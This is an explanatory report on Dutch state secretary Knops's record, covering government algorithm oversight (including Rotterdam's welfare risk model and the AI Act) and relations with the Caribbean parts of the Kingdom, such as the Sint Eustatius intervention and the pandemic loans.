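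The cabinet also continued to develop tools. The best known is the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA), which Utrecht University was writing for the government. An organisation can use it throughout an algorithm's life to find and reduce risks to human rights. Other tools included a handbook to help developers detect discriminatory patterns while still designing a system, and a code for good digital administration. The Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society, would examine how such tools could work in practice. Separate funding went to experiments with AI that protects human rights.

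The four repeated that there were no legal gaps in supervision in principle, but they acknowledged that it was somewhat fragmented. They wanted supervisors to work together more and public bodies to face one consistent set of criteria. The central government's audit service was testing a method for auditing algorithms, and the cabinet would decide later whether to give it a permanent role.

The letter includes a table showing how binding each of fifteen instruments was. Ten were non-binding, and four, including the register and the European law, were still undecided. The only compulsory one was the data protection impact assessment, which European law already required for high-risk processing of personal data. Twenty months after the first letters, none of the safeguards the cabinet itself had developed was compulsory.

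### Rotterdam's welfare algorithm

A week before he signed the agenda, Knops had to explain what the policy meant for a model that Rotterdam used to estimate the chance that something was wrong with a person's welfare benefit. The city had trained the model on the results of earlier investigations. It invited people with high scores for an interview and then assessed their benefit. In April 2021 the city's auditors, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published a critical report. Two GreenLeft members asked Knops about it, and he answered on 3 June (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021).

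The auditors had found that the model could be biased because, although it did not use nationality, it used characteristics such as how well a person spoke Dutch, which can indirectly indicate ethnic background. They also found that people on welfare could not know why the algorithm had selected them, and that the city did not have or did not use enough tools to identify ethical risks. Rotterdam also had no overview of its own algorithms.

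Knops agreed that characteristics indirectly linked to a legally protected ground could make a model biased, that this was harder to spot than direct use of such a ground, and that it had to be prevented. He also relayed the city's defence that an internal audit had found the developers had thought carefully about bias, and that the model's input contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. This defence does not answer the auditors, because the model could still use characteristics that stand in for nationality.

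The members asked whether privacy law allowed a system in which people could not find out why they had been selected. Knops explained the law's transparency requirements and reported that Rotterdam knew it had to communicate more clearly, but he did not say whether the city had complied. The members also brought up SyRI, a fraud detection system that a court had stopped in February 2020 because it intruded too far on privacy. Knops replied that the court had not rejected the use of algorithms against fraud as such, but acknowledged that the auditors had raised the same concerns about transparency and checking whether a model works.

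Asked whether he would have the project stopped, Knops said that municipalities were responsible for obeying the law, including when using algorithms, and that central government helped them with frameworks and policy. Dutch local government does work this way, and a state secretary cannot simply switch off a city's software. But the frameworks he meant were the handbook, the guidelines and the coming IAMA, and Rotterdam was free to ignore all of them.

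His answer about other cities was weaker. He wrote that he had no overview of how municipalities used algorithms and had received no signs of similar problems elsewhere, but without an overview, such problems could have gone unnoticed. A government-wide search for improper use of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models was under way, but it covered municipalities only where they formed part of a larger chain of services.

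The two members also wanted a timetable for Klaver's register. Knops said a register could list the type of algorithm, the data behind it, the quality requirements and a contact for questions. But his ministry was still studying whether a register was useful and necessary, and he gave no timetable beyond promising the letter that became the June agenda.

### What happened after Knops left

In 2022 the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine algorithms against the criteria it had published the year before. It reported in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) that three met all the criteria and six did not. Some organisations had made poor agreements with the outside parties that built or ran their algorithms, some had not properly arranged who could access the data, and some did not check for bias.

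The auditors had chosen algorithms that mattered to people and seemed likely to have problems, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms fell short. They said this explicitly, which answers Knops's objection to their first study. But the new study undercut one of the conclusions he had welcomed, because four of the nine algorithms automatically made some decisions that directly affected citizens or businesses: those for rent benefit, state pensions, medical fitness to drive and pandemic support for businesses.

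The Algemene Rekenkamer also repeated two of its 2021 recommendations. The first was to record agreements about an algorithm and monitor whether people keep to them. Knops had responded to this in 2020 by citing the policy letters of October 2019. The second was to have working IT controls, and he had warned about the administrative burden of these.

The next cabinet changed course on supervision. Its coalition agreement of December 2021 promised an algorithm supervisor, and the data protection authority has had a department for supervising algorithms since January 2023. The department coordinates the work of the existing supervisors and does not replace them, which addresses much of Dekker's concern about overlap. Members of parliament deserve most of the credit for the idea, because Verhoeven and Van der Molen had been asking for stronger supervision since 2019.

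Van Huffelen launched the national algorithm register in December 2022. Knops's cabinet had promised only a trial, so the decision to build the register was hers. But public bodies had no general legal duty to register their algorithms, and in 2025 the government admitted that the register was filling too slowly.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than the 2021 agenda. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. For most high-risk systems, it will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, which is what the IAMA was designed for. Under strict conditions, it also allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias, as the cabinet had wanted to do in Dutch law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December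 2027 for uses such as welfare.

Even then, the act will probably not cover every algorithm that affects Dutch citizens. It applies to AI systems, and its definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Seven of the nine algorithms that the Court of Audit tested were technically simple, including the decision trees for rent benefit and state pensions.

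## How did Knops handle relations with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom?

The Kingdom of the Netherlands consists of four countries: the Netherlands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten. Aruba has governed itself since 1986. Curaçao and Sint Maarten have done so since 10 October 2010, when the Netherlands Antilles, the country they had belonged to, broke up. On the same day, Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba became part of the Netherlands. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Governance of Bonaire, St Eustatius and Saba*, these three islands resemble municipalities but do not belong to a province.

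This gave Knops two very different jobs. The Dutch parliament can pass laws for the three small islands, but the three Caribbean countries run most of their own affairs under the Kingdom Charter, so the Dutch government normally needs their agreement. The Dutch still have a permanent majority in the Kingdom's council of ministers, which consists of the Dutch cabinet plus one minister for each Caribbean country.

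Full ministers had handled Kingdom relations since 2010, and the press on Sint Maarten called the switch to a state secretary a downgrade. State secretaries have no vote in the cabinet, and the islands had just been through a devastating hurricane. But there was also a case for the change. Caribbean Network's *A former Dutch marine to become Minister Plasterk's successor*, which wrongly calls Knops a former marine, reported that Ronald Plasterk had been busy with other parts of his ministry. The Daily Herald's *Knops State Secretary of Kingdom Relations* noted that a state secretary had also held the portfolio from 2007 to 2010.

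### Rebuilding Sint Maarten

Hurricanes Irma and Maria struck Sint Maarten in September 2017, shortly before Knops took office. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on the Netherlands' contribution to the reconstruction of Sint Maarten* (2018) put the damage at €1.9 billion. On 10 November 2017 the Dutch cabinet reserved €550 million for reconstruction as a grant, according to Sint Maarten's General Audit Chamber.

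The Dutch government set two conditions. Sint Maarten had to create an anti-corruption Integrity Chamber, which the Dutch had wanted for years, and let Dutch customs and military police strengthen its border controls. When some local politicians hesitated, Knops told them to "think in the interest of the people of St. Maarten", as quoted in The Daily Herald's *Knops*.

Sint Maarten accepted both conditions in January 2018. Knops then released €7 million for projects that could start quickly, according to *Reconstruction Sint Maarten starts*. NL Times' *Dutch gov't gives green light for Sint Maarten aid* (2018) reported that he later said he regretted that agreement had taken until January, since the money had been available in November. But the delay was partly the Dutch government's choice, because it had used the reconstruction money to settle an older argument about corruption.

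Some of the grant also paid for meeting the conditions. Sint Maarten's prime minister, Leona Romeo-Marlin, said in The Daily Herald's *550 million to fund border control, integrity chamber set up, budget liquidity* that the €550 million had to cover the extra border control, the Integrity Chamber and support for the island's budget.

In April 2018 Knops signed an agreement with the World Bank in Washington to run a trust fund of up to €470 million for Sint Maarten's recovery. He wanted it to focus on the island's accessibility, waste and waste water, and good governance, according to The Daily Herald's *St. Maarten recovery trust fund to hold maximum 470M euros*. The Netherlands, Sint Maarten and the World Bank all had to approve every project.

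This protected the money but did not get it spent quickly. In December 2018, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *A year after the disaster, little aid actually spent on* that much of the spending so far was on preparation and that some had gone towards Sint Maarten's budget deficit. The three parties were also approving projects without being able to weigh them against later proposals.

The World Bank's *Sint Maarten Trust Fund Shows Strategic Results for Long Term Resilience* (2022) lists more than 500 repaired homes, roofs and public facilities, 139 shipwrecks removed and over 10.5 kilometres of shoreline cleaned. The bank also wrote that most of the population was now protected from future disasters, which is a large claim from the organisation managing the fund. People living next to the landfill were still being moved five years after the hurricane, so the island had not yet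 solved the waste problem that Knops had made a priority.

### The takeover of Sint Eustatius

Sint Eustatius has just over 3,000 inhabitants. Its leaders wanted far more autonomy, and the island council had passed a motion to stop applying the two Dutch laws that govern the islands' administration and finances. In May 2017 Plasterk asked a committee of two experienced administrators to investigate, and they reported on 5 February 2018. According to the Dutch government's *Provisions Restoration Act Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), they found lawlessness, financial mismanagement, discrimination, intimidation and the pursuit of personal power. They saw Dutch intervention as the only possible response.

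Knops defended a bill to take over the island's government that same afternoon, in a debate transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2018). He said that when he visited the island in late 2017, most of its leading politicians refused to talk to him. He fully recognised the right to self-determination but thought the island had to pursue it lawfully and through dialogue. In his view, its leaders wanted Dutch money without Dutch interference.

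He also argued that the government would have stepped in long before if this had happened in the European Netherlands. He said earlier ministers had held back because they feared accusations of colonialism. This is a good argument for treating the islanders as equal citizens, but it also counts against The Hague, because in Europe a province would have supervised the municipality and could have acted earlier. Members of parliament reminded Knops that the committee had also criticised the Dutch side for broken promises, neglected reports and a lack of political interest.

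No party opposed the takeover, but several members were uneasy. Henk Krol of 50PLUS said it sounded at first like a coup. Tunahan Kuzu of DENK feared that islanders would see it as colonial behaviour, and asked whether parliament should first decide what would count as sufficient improvement.

Both chambers passed the law unanimously the next day. It dissolved the island council and removed the island's executive and acting governor. Knops appointed Mike Franco as government commissioner and gave him all their powers, according to Rijksdienst Caribisch Nederland's *Central Government commissioner St Eustatius appointed*. A social advisory council was supposed to keep the commissioner in touch with residents' views, but it could not replace an elected council.

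Clyde van Putten, the most prominent ousted politician, called the takeover "an armed coup d'état", as quoted in The Daily Herald's *Van Putten wants Dutch out of UN Security Council*. He and his allies went to court. Their *Legal Brief* (2018) argued that national law could not override the UN Charter, and that the island's status since 2010 denied it the full self-government that international law required. They lost their request for an injunction and later the main case.

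The Daily Herald's *Court approves administrative intervention on St. Eustatius* reports that, in the main ruling, the court found gross neglect and intimidation and held that the state had been obliged to act. The court accepted that the people of Sint Eustatius still had a right to self-determination, but said this right belonged to them and not to their politicians. It added that intervention could even help, because people need a working democracy to debate their future. The court's reasoning is weakest on the island's present status, which it treated as freely chosen partly because the island's executive council had accepted it in 2010. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

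In November 2018, Knops wrote in a letter from the Dutch government (2018) that confidence in the new administration was growing. He did not set out criteria for ending the intervention until that month, nine months after Kuzu had asked for some. The twelve criteria included a clean population register, up-to-date ordinances, a reorganised civil service and sound financial management.

When Knops assessed progress in September 2019, the commissioner had started about half of the planned financial measures and had not begun a fifth. The island had too few qualified financial staff, and its problems were worse than expected. Knops concluded that handing back power would be irresponsible, but he was confident that the island could elect a council in autumn 2020.

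A second law, in force from July 2020, extended the intervention and provided for a return to elected rule in four phases. Knops explained in The Daily Herald's *Unanimous support for law to restore Statia democracy* that the pace would depend on results. This made it harder to hand back power too early, but left the Dutch government to decide when the islanders were ready. Voters elected a new council in October 2020. A year later, the council considered a motion to reject the commissioner's timetable for the remaining steps.

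The council regained the right to appoint the executive in October 2022 and took charge of its own budget in 2023. Alida Francis, who had been government commissioner, became governor on 10 April 2024, and the law lapsed that September. The intervention lasted over six years, whereas the investigators had thought it might need more than two. Knops's successor was in office for most of the last part.

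### Poverty on the three small islands

The February 2018 debate also exposed a disagreement about poverty. Liesbeth van Tongeren of GreenLeft wanted immediate help for people on Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba who could not afford the basics, rather than waiting for a study of living costs due mid-year. André Bosman of the VVD wanted to start with jobs, because he thought subsidies would not last.

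Knops named poverty and unemployment among Sint Eustatius's main problems. He accepted that the Netherlands had made mistakes but said money was not always the obstacle, because the island's government had left available funds unused. This may have been true of roads and waste collection, but it did not answer Van Tongeren, because a better-run island government does not by itself raise pensions or low wages. The investigators had also criticised The Hague for never setting a level for social provision.

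The cabinet later set a benchmark for what islanders needed to live on and raised the minimum wage and benefits in steps. The social affairs ministry led that work, so Knops deserves only part of the credit or blame.

### The pandemic loans

The pandemic cut off the tourism on which Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten depend. All three asked for help under article 36 of the Charter, which requires the Kingdom's countries to assist one another. The Netherlands began lending them money in instalments in April 2020. That month, Knops told the Tweede Kamer that new support would come with extensive conditions because the countries had barely kept earlier agreements on balanced budgets and financial management, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Additional financial support comes with broad conditions* (2020).

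He signed the proposal for the third instalment alone, on 10 July 2020. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voorwaarden derde tranche liquiditeitssteun Landen* (2020) offered Aruba 204 million florins, Curaçao 105 million guilders and Sint Maarten 62 million guilders for three months. A florin and a guilder were each worth about 55 US cents. Curaçao and Sint Maarten first had to prove that they had met the previous conditions, and Knops gave them five days to do so.

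The main new condition was a law to create a Caribbean reform entity, later renamed the Caribbean Body for Reform and Development (COHO). It would supervise reforms in each country and could also run its own projects, give subsidies and buy shares in companies. Each country also had to sign a "country package" of reforms in areas such as public finances, taxes, health care and education. Further loans would depend on the country's progress on its package.

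Many of the conditions, such as reviews of the financial sector, were reasonable protection for a lender. Knops also barred cuts that would weaken the police, courts and prisons, and promised to continue food aid until the end of the year. But other demands had little to do with repaying a loan. Aruba had to give a joint detective team the investigative powers it needed, and to change its immigration law so that relatives of posted Kingdom officials were admitted automatically. Sint Maarten had to process permits for foreign reconstruction workers within three weeks.

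The countries eventually agreed, Curaçao first and Sint Maarten last, around the turn of the year. Curaçao's Raad van Advies, which advises its government on legislation, noted that the first talks aimed at agreeing on the law took place only in August 2020. By then The Hague had already drafted a bill.

### Conditions and autonomy

Knops argued that Dutch taxpayers were taking a risk, that earlier promises had achieved little, and that residents needed governments that could withstand the next shock. The island governments valued the money but thought the Dutch government was using a crisis to take over decisions that belonged to them.

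In its opinion of 3 March 2021, the Council of State, acting as adviser to the whole Kingdom, agreed with parts of both arguments (Raad van State van het Koninkrijk, 2022). It considered it self-evident that the loans should depend on reforms, as International Monetary Fund loans do. But lenders like the Fund normally set targets and withhold money if a country misses them, whereas the reform body would do part of the governing itself. For example, it could finance schools or hospitals without the country's government being able to stop it.

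The council thought this would make the reforms less likely to succeed. Two authorities responsible for the same work could get in each other's way or blame each other, and the countries would feel less committed. The packages were also so vague that The Hague could keep adding conditions. The council doubted that the plan fitted the Charter's principle of autonomy and advised the government to reconsider it.

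Knops had concluded from the broken agreements that the countries needed closer control, but a body that did their work for them would not have taught them to do it. This is the most convincing criticism of his approach because it accepts his reasons for demanding reform.

Knops could reply that no country had to accept the law, which was formally correct because it required the consent of all four governments. But the countries were short of money in the middle of a pandemic, and refusing would have been very expensive. Talks continued after the council's opinion, and long negotiations with Curaçao's new prime minister, Gilmar Pisas, led to another agreement in August 2021. In December the Kingdom's ministers postponed a decision on Aruba's request for another 80 million florins. They ruled out new loans and any exemption from the balanced-budget rule until the countries committed politically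 to the law, as Curaçao Chronicle's *No liquidity support, no deficit without political commitment* (2021) reported.

The countries also had no proper way to challenge such decisions. Since 2010 the Charter has required an arrangement for settling disputes within the Kingdom, but in March 2026 the Raad van State van het Koninkrijk (2026) was still advising on a bill to create one, which Aruba's representative in The Hague had submitted.

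### How the reform body and the loans ended

Van Huffelen revised the bill after she succeeded Knops, but the Caribbean parliaments remained critical. She dropped the reform body in January 2023. On 4 April 2023 the four governments signed a mutual arrangement instead. It left the Caribbean countries in charge of their own reforms and gave The Hague no independent power to enforce them.

The reforms continued under the new arrangement, as did the temporary organisation in the interior ministry that had been supplying experts and money since 2020. In *Contouren van vooruitgang* (van der Sluijs Plantz, Bermudez and colleagues, 2026), an independent committee evaluated the cooperation and found that it had helped to get reforms started, although many were still moving from plans to implementation. The original agenda had been too broad for small administrations to carry out all at once, and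 people still brought up the pressure under which the countries had accepted it. The committee recommended continuing the cooperation after the arrangement expires in April 2027.

This supports Knops's view that the countries needed reform and outside help. It also suggests that the help did not have to come from the reform body, though the evaluators could not test whether the countries would have started reforming without pressure from the loans.

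The loans totaled €1.17 billion and fell due on 10 October 2023. Van Huffelen offered to refinance them, again with conditions, and told the Tweede Kamer what each country had signed. A year later Curaçao and Sint Maarten got better terms, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Still Owes XCG 842 Million on COVID Liquidity Loan*.

| Country | Terms in October 2023 | Terms in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
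| Aruba | 20 years at 6.9% | No new loan needed |
| Curaçao | Short-term loan at 5.1% | 20 years at 2.9% |
| Sint Maarten | One year at 3.4% | 30 years at 2.9% |

Aruba paid the highest rate because it had not agreed to a Kingdom law on financial supervision, which Knops had demanded in July 2020. The obstacle to a long-term loan for Curaçao and Sint Maarten in 2023 was the lack of a deal to rescue ENNIA, a troubled pension insurer. In August 2026 Curaçao still owed about €414 million, due in 2043. The Dutch government plans to evaluate the refinancing but has not set a completion date, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Netherlands to Review Effectiveness of Curaçao COVID Loan Refinancing*.
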